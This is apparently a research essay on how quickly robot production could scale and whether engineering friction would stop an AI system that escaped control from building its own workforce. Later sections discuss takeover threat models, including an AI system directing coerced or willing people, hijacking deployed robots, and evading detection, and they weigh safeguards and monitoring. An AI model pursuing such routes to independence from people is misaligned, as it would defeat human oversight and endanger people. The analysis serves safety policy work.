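Davidson and Hadshar estimate the doubling time of the robot stock in two ways. One compares what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022 American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of plant and equipment (the figures are given in billions in the note, evidently by mistake), so they needed about two years to produce as much value as their plant and equipment were worth. Better management by AI systems might cut that time by a factor of two to four. Robots would add some costs, but factories could run day and night. The resulting estimate is a doubling time of about a year or less.

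The other estimate is based on how soon a humanoid would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works round the clock and matches the most productive workers would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. But today's price includes the cost of the robot factory spread over about ten years. If factories had to pay for themselves in two years, that part of the cost would be five times as high, and rushed construction would add to it. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to between one and two years, then shorten it to about a year because AI systems would replace expensive engineers and managers.

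The payback estimate is less reliable than an estimate based on manufacturing time because it depends on wages. A robot earns $240,000 only while human labour is scarce enough to command today's wages. A billion robots would push wages down, which would lengthen the payback time but not the time needed to make parts such as gears.

Both estimates assume that capable robots and abundant AI labour already exist. In the real world, Davidson and Hadshar conclude, the first doublings would probably take a few years each. The world's robot stock last doubled in six years, while solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years when demand was high.

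Growth could then speed up. If improved designs halve the resources that each robot needs, the same factories make twice as many robots and the growth rate doubles. Based on cost records from other industries, Davidson and Hadshar suggest that this would happen after one to five doublings of the robot stock. They use animals as an outer limit, since rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days. This shows that fast copying is physically possible, but animals eat food that other organisms have already made, and nobody knows how to build machines that reproduce as they do.

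The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* argues that sharply falling research productivity undercuts forecasts in which research speeds up further research. This objection applies mainly to the later acceleration, because the early doublings in production need more factories but no new ideas.

### The growth rate of an economy without workers

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, asks how fast the economy could grow if AGI systems and their robots did all the work and the economy reinvested everything. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. Binder tracks what each industry needs from the others, using the American government's input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. This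 is more realistic than comparing the value of all factory output with the value of all plant, because a shampoo factory can't make lathes.

Von Neumann also devised the method for this calculation. Without wear, the condition for balanced growth, in which every industry grows at the same rate, is

x = Ax + gKx

Here x is a list of what each industry produces in a year. A gives the goods that each industry uses up per dollar of its output, such as the steel in a car. K gives the buildings and machines that each industry must own per dollar of yearly output, and g is the growth rate. All output therefore goes into inputs (Ax) or new plant (gKx), and nobody consumes anything. Binder's version also subtracts the goods that replace worn-out plant, which adds a term:

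x = Ax + Dx + gKx

D gives the plant that wears out each year per dollar of output.

Suppose that in a single industry, $1 of plant makes $1.20 of goods a year. Half of that pays for inputs, and the other $0.60 buys new plant. If new plant starts work once a year, the original dollar becomes $1.60 after one year and $2.56 after two, so the stock doubles in about 1.5 years. If new plant starts work immediately, as in Binder's calculation, the stock doubles in about 1.2 years. If a tenth of the plant also wears out each year, only $0.50 is left for growth, and the doubling time when new plant starts work immediately rises to 1.4 years.

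In an economy that makes only machines and materials, the proportions of the two industries also matter. For example, each dollar of machines might take $0.40 of materials to make, and each dollar of materials might take $0.20 of other materials. A dollar of yearly output might require $1 of installed machines in the machine industry and $1.50 in the materials industry.

This economy has to make $0.50 of materials for every dollar of machines, with $0.40 going to the machine makers and $0.10 to the materials industry itself. Making $1 of machines a year, along with those materials, takes $1.75 of installed machines, $1 in one industry and $0.75 in the other. Adding $1 of new machines a year to that stock makes it grow by 57 per cent a year, so it doubles in 1.2 years. If the economy had too few materials plants, some machine factories would stand idle until it built more plants.

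*The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of posts by Binder, performs this calculation for 398 industries. The table converts his growth rates into doubling times for the whole economy's output. Each row adds an assumption to those in the rows above it.

| What the calculation includes | Plants run as they do now | Plants run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Cost of robots and computing | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
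| Mining and fuel twice as demanding | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Waits for buildings and equipment | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

Today's economy grows far more slowly than it would if labour were free, because there would be no workers for the extra factories. People consume about four-fifths of its output, and most of the rest replaces worn-out buildings and machinery. Data from 18 rich countries give roughly similar results for the free-labour case, so the result is not specific to American industry.

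### Which obstacles change the growth rate?

The cost of robots matters more than Binder's article suggests. His main case assumes a $30,000 robot that works almost without a break and replaces about four full-time workers. In the series, a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years with plants running as they do now, although the article says that such an increase would not affect growth significantly. Slow robots have a similar effect, because more of them are needed for the same work. At 20 per cent of a human's speed, the figure that a staff member gave for UBTECH's training centre, the work would take five times as many robots.

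Waiting for buildings and equipment lowers the growth rate because every new generation of plant has to wait again. In the one-industry example, suppose all new plant takes two years to come into use. Today's $0.60 then has to equip the larger economy that will exist in two years, so the growth rate must satisfy

g × e^(2g) = 0.6

The solution is a growth rate of about 0.32 per year, so the doubling time rises from 1.2 to 2.2 years. If every factory has to wait for its gear-grinding machine, the whole system's growth is permanently slower, whereas a single late delivery would delay only one factory.

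Binder assumes average waits of six months for buildings and one month for equipment. These waits are shorter than construction times because builders commit materials gradually, so a building that takes a year to put up ties up its materials for about six months on average. Even with average waits of two years for buildings and six months for equipment, the economy would double in about 1.5 years in the day-and-night case, without allowing for consumption or harder mining.

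Minerals would slow growth only slightly, because mining is a small part of the economy. Copper would be the most troublesome major metal. If the economy grew to ten times its size, miners would have to use ore so poor that each tonne of copper would need about 3.3 times as much equipment. For dysprosium, which helps magnets withstand heat, *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggests mining 50 to 100 times as much rare earth material as the dysprosium required and storing or discarding the rest. This would be wasteful, but a very rich economy could afford it.

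Oil is the exception, because building an economy four times as large would use up most of what remains. Switching to nuclear power at the costs projected for 2030 would lengthen the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.4 years, and switching to solar power with four hours of battery storage would lengthen it to 1.5 years. One reader objected that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed.

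Binder's tables can't show a shortage of a single part such as a reducer, because each industry in them combines thousands of products and a reducer counts as an ordinary piece of equipment. Another reader suspected that advanced chips would be the real bottleneck. Binder doubted it, because chips are a small share of all plant and equipment, but he said he had not investigated in detail and might have missed a bottleneck hidden inside a larger industry. The calculation also leaves out foreign trade, so it assumes that American plants could make the magnets and gears the country now imports, and that production doesn't depend on Chinese export licences.

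The most important assumption is full automation. Binder accepts that people may still have to do some tasks, but he argues that this would limit growth less than people expect. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers. The calculation is the same as for a robot with 95 per cent closure, and if production doubled every year, it could grow for 4.3 years before reaching that limit. Binder expects that somebody would have automated the remaining task by then. His argument relies on workers being able to retrain, so it doesn't apply to a missing material such as neodymium, which can't be made from other materials.

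Binder also points out that economists who forecast slow growth are in effect forecasting that full automation won't happen, which is a claim about technology. His own result likewise depends on whether full automation happens. A forum user who reposted an interview with Binder (Moorhouse, 2026, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*) commented that his analyses show an industrial explosion to be possible but "say very little about its likelihood".

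### Getting there from today's economy

Yearly doubling requires a mix of industries that no country has. Machinery makes up 1.1 per cent of American output but would make up 17.1 per cent of the fastest-growing economy. Primary metals would have to rise from 0.6 to 6.7 per cent of output, and construction from 4.7 to 19.5 per cent.

The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates how quickly the United States could change the mix of what it produces without reducing anyone's consumption. Output of machinery and metals can double within months because it is now small compared with what growth requires. Energy is slowest because power plants are expensive and the country already has a lot of them. If plants ran day and night, new plants took half a year to come into use, and the economy saved half its output, energy production would take 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 years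 to double again.

In the series, robot manufacturing would make up only 1.4 per cent of output in the fastest-growing economy. If one robot working round the clock replaces four workers, 3,000 robots could fill the 12,000 jobs planned at Tesla's Fremont plant, and the plant would make that many in less than two days at full speed. A shortage of assembly workers would therefore not hold back robot output for long. Capable robots would make a larger difference in the mines, steelworks, gear plants and building sites that supply the assembly line, where labour has to expand along with everything else.

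All these figures are based on production methods staying as they are today. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calls this too conservative, because companies chose these methods when labour was expensive and would choose others if robot labour were cheap. Changing methods would shorten the doubling times, while shortages inside an industry would lengthen them.

### A billion robots from car plants

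Converting existing factories would be a faster route. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Benjamin Todd starts from the roughly 90 million cars that the world makes each year, which weigh 135 billion kg at 1,500 kg each. If conversion wastes half of that capacity and a robot weighs 80 kg, the same industry could make about 840 million robots a year. Todd rounds this to a billion and thinks the conversion might take less than five years.

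Todd expects demand on that scale because robots would become cheap. If each doubling of production cuts the cost by 20 per cent, as happened with solar energy, ten doublings would lower the cost of a $100,000 robot to about $10,000. A robot used round the clock for three years would then cost around 40 cents an hour, plus repairs, electricity and computing.

Todd's estimate of output assumes that car plants could make half a kilogram of robot for every kilogram of car. Car plants have presses, paint shops and assembly lines, but not machines that cut gears to within a few micrometres. At six planetary reducers per robot, 840 million robots would need about 1,700 times the world's present output of these reducers. Todd acknowledges that another input, such as a type of sensor, might become the bottleneck. He also calculates that without car plants, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion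 would take 17 years even if output doubled every year.

A much more pessimistic reader said that factories are rarely the bottleneck. Large car plants depend on whole regions of suppliers, and a single missing component can stop them. Robots also need much finer work than cars, and each one needs calibration after assembly. The reader expected robots to take 20 years to move from the laboratory to mass production.

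Other replies predicted faster growth than Todd did. One reader guessed that a wartime effort by people alone could raise output tenfold a year and reach a billion robots a year in five years. With superintelligent AI in charge, the same reader expected this to take about one year. An AI system could study decades of data from car and robot companies, plan the conversion of existing factories in a week, and have them making a million robots a year six months later. The argument rests largely on differences between human companies. If one space company can work several times as fast as another under the same physical constraints, the reader reasoned, better management must make a large difference.

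Todd thought a further fivefold speed-up from superintelligence was plausible, but he doubted the wartime figure because production in the Second World War did not grow tenfold a year for five years. American tank output, one of the fastest cases in Epoch's comparison, grew about 4.5-fold a year. Going from 10,000 to a billion in one year would mean doubling output every 22 days. Converting existing plants could speed up a few of those doublings. But the reader argued about how fast managers decide and gave no way to test a gear or cure concrete in less time.

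### What the models leave out

Denain and Rivière's range is far lower because they account for the parts needed. They consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. They also assume that human managers run the expansion, and they mostly set aside robots that build robots, which they expect to matter only after companies have put many capable robots to work.

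Their figures are easier to reconcile with Binder's than they look, because his model gives the number of robots in existence after four years, about 20 million, while they forecast yearly output after three. Suppose humanoid output grows at a constant percentage rate from 200,000 a year at the end of 2027, their own starting point, to between 5 and 10 million a year three years later, and continues growing at that rate for a fourth year. Makers would then have built between 13 and 28 million robots. The range they call clearly achievable gives only 4 to 8 million. Binder's model is still faster, since its figure is for the United States alone, but the gap is not enormous.

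| Model | Obstacles it includes | Obstacles it assumes away | Assumption that changes the answer most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Cost and time of building factories quickly | Scarce parts, export controls | Robots can do every physical job that people do |
| Binder | Each industry's inputs and plant, wear, construction waits, poorer ore | Scarce parts within an industry, trade restrictions | Full automation from the start |
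| Todd | Size of the car industry, losses in conversion | Precision gears, suppliers, calibration | Car capacity converts to robots by weight |
| Denain and Rivière | Factory building, workers, supply of each major part | Export controls, and any gain from AI managers or robot labour | Demand surges at the end of 2027 |

For the first three or four years after robots become capable, Denain and Rivière's range deserves the most weight because it is the only one that counts reducers. Robot labour adds little in that period because there are few robots and the gear plants are still under construction. After that, their method becomes less useful and Binder's becomes more relevant, provided that closure is nearly complete by then.

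Combining the two gives a rough timeline. If output is between 1.5 and 10 million humanoids a year at the end of 2030 and then doubles every year, it reaches Todd's figure of a billion a year between 2037 and 2040. If it doubles every two years, it reaches that figure between 2044 and 2049. All of these dates become a year later for each year after 2027 that it takes for robots to be worth buying in such numbers.

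## Can engineering friction be relied on to restrain autonomous production?

Even if output doubles every year after 2030, the world will not make a billion robots a year before 2037. That sounds reassuring to people who fear that an AI system might escape human control. Such a system would be stuck in data centres that people own and power, and it could not quickly make itself a workforce. Spelled out, the reassuring argument has four premises:

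- An AI system acting on its own would need robots that it had built.
- Engineering friction prevents it from building them.
- The friction will last as AI systems improve.
- Nothing else can do the work of those robots.

Friction restrains the AI system if all four are true. Otherwise, it may still delay the system, but nobody can rely on it.

### Would an AI system need robots of its own?

The research group AI Impacts argues that an AI system that killed the people it depends on would not survive unless it had already replaced their work. Data centres get their electricity from a grid that people run and repair. The chips inside them last about five to seven years, and each step in making new ones depends on a few firms whose engineers carry much of the knowledge in their heads. Michael Vermeer, a researcher at the American policy institute RAND, similarly writes in Scientific American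 that an AI system set on wiping out humanity would need to be able to carry on without human support, control key physical systems and persuade people to help it.

Good robots would not be enough either. AI Impacts points out that most people have capable hands and still find particular skills hard to learn. In his conversation with Cotra, Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories.

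The argument so far concerns an AI system with the extreme aim of outlasting humanity. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra finds it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep control of it while people still did key physical tasks for them, much as a dictator relies on others to grow his food. AI Impacts also accepts that an AI system without long-term goals might not care about its own survival, though it would then have less reason to seek power. One reader objects that the AI Impacts essay overstates the difficulties because it leaves out how an AI system would try to solve them.

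An AI system would therefore need robots to become permanently independent of people, but it is doubtful that it would need them to gain money, influence or control of a government.

### Which obstacles would more intelligence remove?

Whether friction prevents production depends on what is needed to remove it. An AI system can apply more intelligence to a problem fairly easily, but somebody has to supply money and labour. The table therefore covers intelligence, money and labour separately.

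| Obstacle | Does more intelligence ease it? | Does more money or labour ease it? | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design faults | Yes, a great deal | Somewhat, by paying for more prototypes | Measurements on real parts |
| Reducers | A little, through designs that need fewer | Yes | A few years of building gear plants |
| Magnets | Partly, through motors that need fewer or weaker ones | Yes, if the owner will sell | About five years for new plants outside China |
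| Heat | Partly, through better postures and pacing | Partly, through larger motors or more robots to share the work | Heat still rises with the square of the torque |
| Batteries | A little, through less wasted movement | Yes, through spare batteries and chargers | Short range away from a charger |
| Factory time | Partly, by overlapping the steps | Partly, by converting existing plants | Curing, deliveries and wear tests |
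| Closure | Partly, through designs that need fewer outside parts | Yes, but across many industries | Chips and other goods that few firms can make |

Ingenuity or money can at least partly overcome every obstacle in the table. Heat comes closest to being an exception, but it limits how much each robot can do, and a factory can compensate with more robots or with fixed machines. A refused export licence is harder to get past than any of the engineering problems, because a government can block a sale however capable or well funded the buyer is.

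The third column is the best evidence for the reassuring argument. Limits on gears, magnets and factories can be overcome mainly with money and labour, and nobody has to give those to an AI system. The agent that ran a San Francisco shop got its $100,000 from its makers, who also helped it to sign the lease. Friction should therefore restrain an AI system acting alone far more than it restrains Tesla, but much of that restraint lasts only as long as people refuse to help.

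The sceptics mostly describe autonomous production as slow to achieve, not impossible. Lee expects that going from a prototype with all the abilities of a human body to 100 million or a billion affordable, repairable robots would take 10 to 20 years. In a scenario described by a reader commenting on Inference Magazine's essay, superintelligent AI arrives when robots are too scarce and too limited to replace people, so people build the factories and do the research. Better robots then speed up the work until it can continue without people. The reader expects a "substantial delay" before that point.

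Binder denies that hardware is what holds robots back. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with a split hook that has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch. These examples show that crude hands can do skilled work under good control. They answer the objection about dexterity much better than those about supply and wear, because they don't show that anyone can obtain millions of precision gears or that a robot's fingers will last a year.

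### Does the friction last as AI improves?

Physical production takes longer to improve than AI does. According to Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), training a new leading AI model takes about three months, bringing new technology into chip factories and printing a stock of new chips takes many months, and building a new chip factory takes years. If a gear plant takes two years to build, developers could train eight models one after another in that time, so the system that runs the finished plant could be far more capable than the one that planned it.

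This weakens the case for lasting friction, because the obstacles that more intelligent AI can overcome may shrink while the factories are still being built. Design faults already seem to be getting less common, since GPT-6 Astra got many more assemblies right than GPT-4o in Dong and colleagues' tests.

The better opposing argument comes from Inference Magazine, which expects very capable AI to reduce the number of physical test cycles without eliminating them. How much friction remains therefore depends on how far simulation can replace physical tests. A wear test takes as long whether a person or an AI designed the joint, but a company that runs it once can build any number of robots to the same design.

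Binder argues that a few years of slow adoption by companies are "a rounding error" compared with the uncertainty about whether AI that can do human work will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable for a forecast of the date, but less so for a government that has to prepare, because a few years between the arrival of such an AI system and the first autonomous factories may be all the time it has.

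### What is a delay worth?

If the robot stock grows by repeated doubling, a short formula gives the time it takes to reach a target:

t = T × log₂(M ÷ N)

T is the doubling time of the robot stock, N is the starting number of robots and M is the target number. Growing from 10,000 robots to just over 10 million takes ten doublings, or ten years if the stock doubles every year. The table shows how different kinds of friction change the time needed to reach the target.

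| Change | Time if the stock doubles every year | Time if it doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 years | 5 years |
| Growth starts a year late | 11 years | 6 years |
| Growth starts from 1,000 robots | 13.3 years | 6.7 years |
| Each doubling takes twice as long | 20 years | 10 years |
| A shortage holds the stock at 5 million | Never | Never |

Cutting the starting stock to a tenth adds about 3.3 doublings (log₂(10) is 3.32) to the number needed to reach a given size. This delays growth by 3.3 years if the stock doubles every year, and by 1.7 years if it doubles every six months.

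Slower doubling delays production much more, because it also doubles every later wait, so the next thousandfold increase would again take 20 years instead of 10. A queue for gear-grinding machines at every new factory would slow doubling in this way. The shortage in the last row restrains production even more, but only while it lasts.

The starting stock of robots is small now, which offers some protection, but ordinary companies are weakening that protection by building more. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, reports that China made 12,800 humanoids in 2025, about 90 per cent of the world total. If shipments in 2026 match market researchers' forecasts, output will have grown three- to fourfold in a year. At that rate, it would grow tenfold in about two years, and ordinary companies would have completed the 3.3 doublings before any AI system had built a robot for itself.

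The wait also depends on how many robots an AI system needs. Replacing the world's workforce would take many doublings, but a system that needed only a thousand robots would wait through hardly any, since companies already make more than that every month.

Binder calculates that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year gives four times the production. By the same arithmetic, an AI system that starts two years late will have a quarter of the robots it would otherwise have had at any later date, as long as the doubling continues. The delay helps people only if they use it. If they spend it building robots as fast as they can, there may be more machines in the world when the AI system starts than there would have been without the delay.

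### What could take the place of its own robots?

People are the most obvious substitute for robots. Lee and Cotra agree that an AI system could direct workers through cameras and earpieces well before robots can do everything, but they disagree about how many workers it would need. Cotra asks whether a thousand unskilled people might be enough to sustain a population of AI systems. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions, because the jobs that machines can't finish are scattered around the world. A system that needs material from a mine in Chile, for example, would need workers at that mine.

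Cotra guesses that today's AI systems also depend on tens of millions of people. Once that number falls to thousands or hundreds, she argues, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could be enough. AI Impacts similarly argues that winning the cooperation of everyone with the relevant skills is much harder than persuading a small, chosen group. The need for human labour therefore restrains autonomous production today, but every robot that replaces a worker weakens that restraint, no matter who built the robot.

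An AI system could also take over robots already in use, which it would not have to build. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) count driverless cars, drones and household machines as robots, along with humanoids. They warn that millions of them may one day be "a software update away" from serving an adversary, which could be a hostile state, a criminal group or an AI system acting on its own.

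Good security practice could greatly reduce the risk of robots being hacked, and a hacked robot vacuum cleaner can do far less harm than a hacked humanoid. According to MERICS, most industrial robots in Chinese factories are fixed machines that do a single job. Such machines could not run a power station or build more robots, so they are a poor substitute for a workforce, although some could still do damage. If owners protected nine out of ten capable robots from outside control, an AI system could start with only a tenth as many.

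Engineering friction also does less to restrain the production of simpler machines. Small drones don't need the precision reducers that limit humanoid output, and manufacturers already produce them by the million for the war in Ukraine. Drones can't mine ore or repair a turbine, so they would not make an AI system independent of people. But a shortage of reducers is a poor measure of how dangerous an AI system could be if it wanted to threaten people rather than replace them.

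The most important substitute is a government or company that wants the robots built anyway. According to a Reuters review cited in Wilson Center's *The Deployment Gap*, Chinese authorities had directed more than $20 billion towards humanoids and related technology. Government purchases of humanoids and associated systems rose from about 4.7 million yuan in 2023 to 214 million in 2024. In January 2026, eight Chinese departments called for pilot plants, training grounds and early use in factories.

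In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss why authoritarian states might have an advantage in expanding industry, and whether such a state could lose the race to build AGI but still build the larger industry. Binder's argument doesn't depend on the type of government. He argues that if one American state bans the robots, the factories will move to a neighboring state, and if the United States gives them up, China will gain a vastly larger industrial base. Even if both countries agreed to stop, they would have to keep every other country from starting, and Binder concludes that someone would accept the robots.

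An owner like this has the money, land, workers and suppliers that an AI system acting alone would lack. It also has reasons to keep control of its robots, and it employs people who could notice if it lost that control. These restraints are real, but they depend on how well the owner runs its security, not on how hard parts are to manufacture. The premise that nothing can substitute for an AI system's own production is the weakest of the four.

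### How does friction compare with a deliberate safeguard?

Suppose a care robot's arm can't push harder than 50 newtons. It would behave the same in a test whether its motor was too weak to push harder or the maker had capped the force so that the robot couldn't hurt anyone. But a weak motor limits the arm only until the maker fits a better one, which it is probably already working on. If the force is capped, somebody has checked the cap and somebody would have to decide to raise it.

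Nobody maintains engineering friction, and thousands of engineers are paid to remove it. It isn't tested as a restraint either, so the first sign that it had failed might be a working autonomous factory. In an emergency, an alarmed government could not make steel wear faster, but it could tighten a rule quickly. Binder mentions that the American government placed Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 under temporary export control within days of its release.

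Vermeer and colleagues describe safeguards that robot makers could build in. A robot would have only the speed, strength, sensors and computing power that its job requires, and the maker would have to justify anything more. It would also have an encrypted channel through which an authorised person could take over, and a safe way to shut down. Vermeer and colleagues also suggest barring AGI from the software that controls mobile robots, and banning fully autonomous plants that make and deliver hazardous materials if the benefits can't justify the risk. Somebody is responsible for each of these measures, and an inspector can check whether it works.

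Friction has some advantages over rules. It works without anyone monitoring it, it can't be repealed, and it applies even in countries that have signed no agreement, since a motor overheats under the same load in Texas and Liuzhou. Safeguards can lapse or exist only on paper, and Vermeer and colleagues concede that a ban works only if the parties agree that it is necessary, which they may not when the robots are worth so much. These are good reasons to value friction while it lasts and to use the time to put rules in place, but not to do without rules.

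### Would anyone see it coming?

AI Impacts is somewhat reassured that physical work is visible. To be sure it could survive alone, an AI system would have to practise making chips and running a power grid, which people could detect far more easily than deception about its aims.

Part orders give good warning of a robot workforce on a national scale but poor warning of a small one. Denain and Rivière estimate output at 0.09 robots a year per square foot. At that rate, a plant making a million humanoids a year would cover about 11 million square feet, or one square kilometre. It would also need 6 million planetary reducers a year, double what the world makes now. Gear makers and power companies would notice, and the plant would be visible in satellite images. Making ten thousand humanoids a year would take about 110,000 square feet, the area of one and a half football pitches, and 2 per cent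 of the world's planetary reducers. The industry expects to ship five or six times that many robots in 2026, so a buyer of this size would be an ordinary customer.

Outsiders can also see a factory without knowing whether people or machines run it. UBTECH opened its plant publicly but hasn't disclosed how much of the work its robots do by themselves. Cotra expects a period in which people do odd jobs throughout the AI supply chain and nobody is sure how replaceable they are.

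Cotra and Lee would watch for different warning signs. Lee calls humanoids "a canary in the coal mine". He expects people to keep a small share of most jobs, so he would worry if companies began to use humanoids as drop-in replacements for a growing share of workers. Cotra would count any machine that takes over a human task in chip making or power supply, whatever its shape. Her test seems safer, because a factory can replace its last workers with machines that aren't humanoid.

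### Would present trade controls serve?

Governments already control trade in robots and their parts, but they wrote the rules with rival states in mind. China's magnet licences depend on what is exported and who receives it, and the American import ban depends on where a robot comes from. The American Security Robotics Act, a bill introduced in March 2026, would limit the American government's use of Chinese humanoids and other ground robots, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Proposed Chinese Robot Ban Is Latest U.S. Tech Sovereignty Move* (2026). None of these measures depends on whether a person or an AI system is giving the orders, and none covers a Chinese plant that uses Chinese magnets and keeps its robots in China.

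Such controls may even reduce friction over time. When one country restricts magnets or robots, others have a reason to build their own plants, which adds capacity worldwide and leaves fewer suppliers that could limit production by refusing to sell. Vermeer and colleagues face this tension too, since they want to restrict the most dangerous combinations of robot abilities but also suggest that the United States expand its robot industry so that China doesn't dominate the field.

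The controls do create licensing offices, customs records and lists of parts that a safety regime could use. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sorted robot components into actuation, power, computing and sensor systems in its response to an American government inquiry into robot imports. Regulators would need a list like this before they could monitor parts sales for any purpose.

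### Proposals to monitor robots

China has gone furthest in tracking finished robots. In May 2026 it launched a platform in Beijing that follows each humanoid from production to recycling, as described in TechNode's *China launches first humanoid robot lifecycle management platform in Beijing* (2026). Every robot gets a 29-character code that identifies the country, the company, the model and the individual machine. The rule is "no code, no market access", according to Xinhua's *China rolls out "digital ID" system to regulate booming humanoid robot sector* (2026). By early June more than 100 companies had joined and the platform had issued codes to over 28,000 robots of 200 models. Under the system, makers must also recall robots with common defects and may not refurbish and resell scrapped ones.

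China makes about nine-tenths of the world's humanoids, so this registry could cover most of them, but its purpose is to settle who is liable when a robot fails. Beijing Daily's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026) lists traceable origins, risk prevention, clear accountability and lower costs for companies among the platform's aims. A robot's code identifies the firm that made it, but not the software directing it. The registry may also be more useful for counting robots than for limiting them, because it belongs to a government that wants the industry to grow.

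A forum post, *We don't even measure national robotic labor capacity*, proposes that statistical agencies publish the amount of work robots do every quarter, as they do with unemployment. The measure adds up, for each type of robot,

number of robots × hours worked per year × task factor

The task factor is the share of a person's work that a robot does in an hour. At a factor of 0.8, a million robots working 6,000 hours a year would do 4.8 billion hours of work, as much as 2.5 million people. The post acknowledges that the task factor is its weakest number. Its suggested range starts at 0.5, but a staff member reported a current level of 0.2 from the training centre in Liuzhou. At 0.2, 50,000 humanoids would do the work of about 31,000 people, compared with 125,000 at 0.8.

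The post also proposes that governments tie the growth of the robot workforce to the rate at which people leave the labour force, about 4.5 million a year in the United States. If growth exceeded that limit, a levy on robot hours would pay for retraining. By the post's conversion, the US limit would be 1.8 million new robots a year. A limit that high might protect jobs, but it would take effect far too late to warn of an AI system that needed a few thousand robots. The author, who discloses investments in robotics companies, including Apptronik, says the policy would benefit the industry.

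Cotra's proposal fits the safety question more closely. She wants researchers to go through the whole chain that produces AI, from mines to chip factories, record which tasks people still do, and count how many of those people the AI systems could lose without being affected. Repeating the count would show whether the number was falling. The data would be hard to get because companies have little reason to publish how few workers they need. One overlooked task could also change the answer.

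Other proposals deal with what robots are allowed to do. *Embodied AI* (2025) finds gaps in American, European and British policy and recommends mandatory testing and certification, and clearer rules on liability. Vermeer and colleagues want permanent institutions like those that oversee aviation, and want the government to track how far robot makers have combined their machines with advanced AI. They acknowledge that nearly every restriction on capable robots has an economic cost, that some makers will ignore the rules or follow only the letter of them, and that inspections may not keep up with the number of robots.

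None of these schemes counts reducers or actuators, although gears would run short first. Monitoring parts works best when few firms make them and they have few other uses. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, argues that AI chips meet these conditions, so watching a few key suppliers would be enough to stop secret production. Robot parts meet them less well, because gears also go into machine tools and industrial arms, and motors and batteries go into many other products. Sales of precision reducers could still reveal a very large build-up, but for anything smaller, the chips that run the AI system are probably easier to watch than the parts of its robots.
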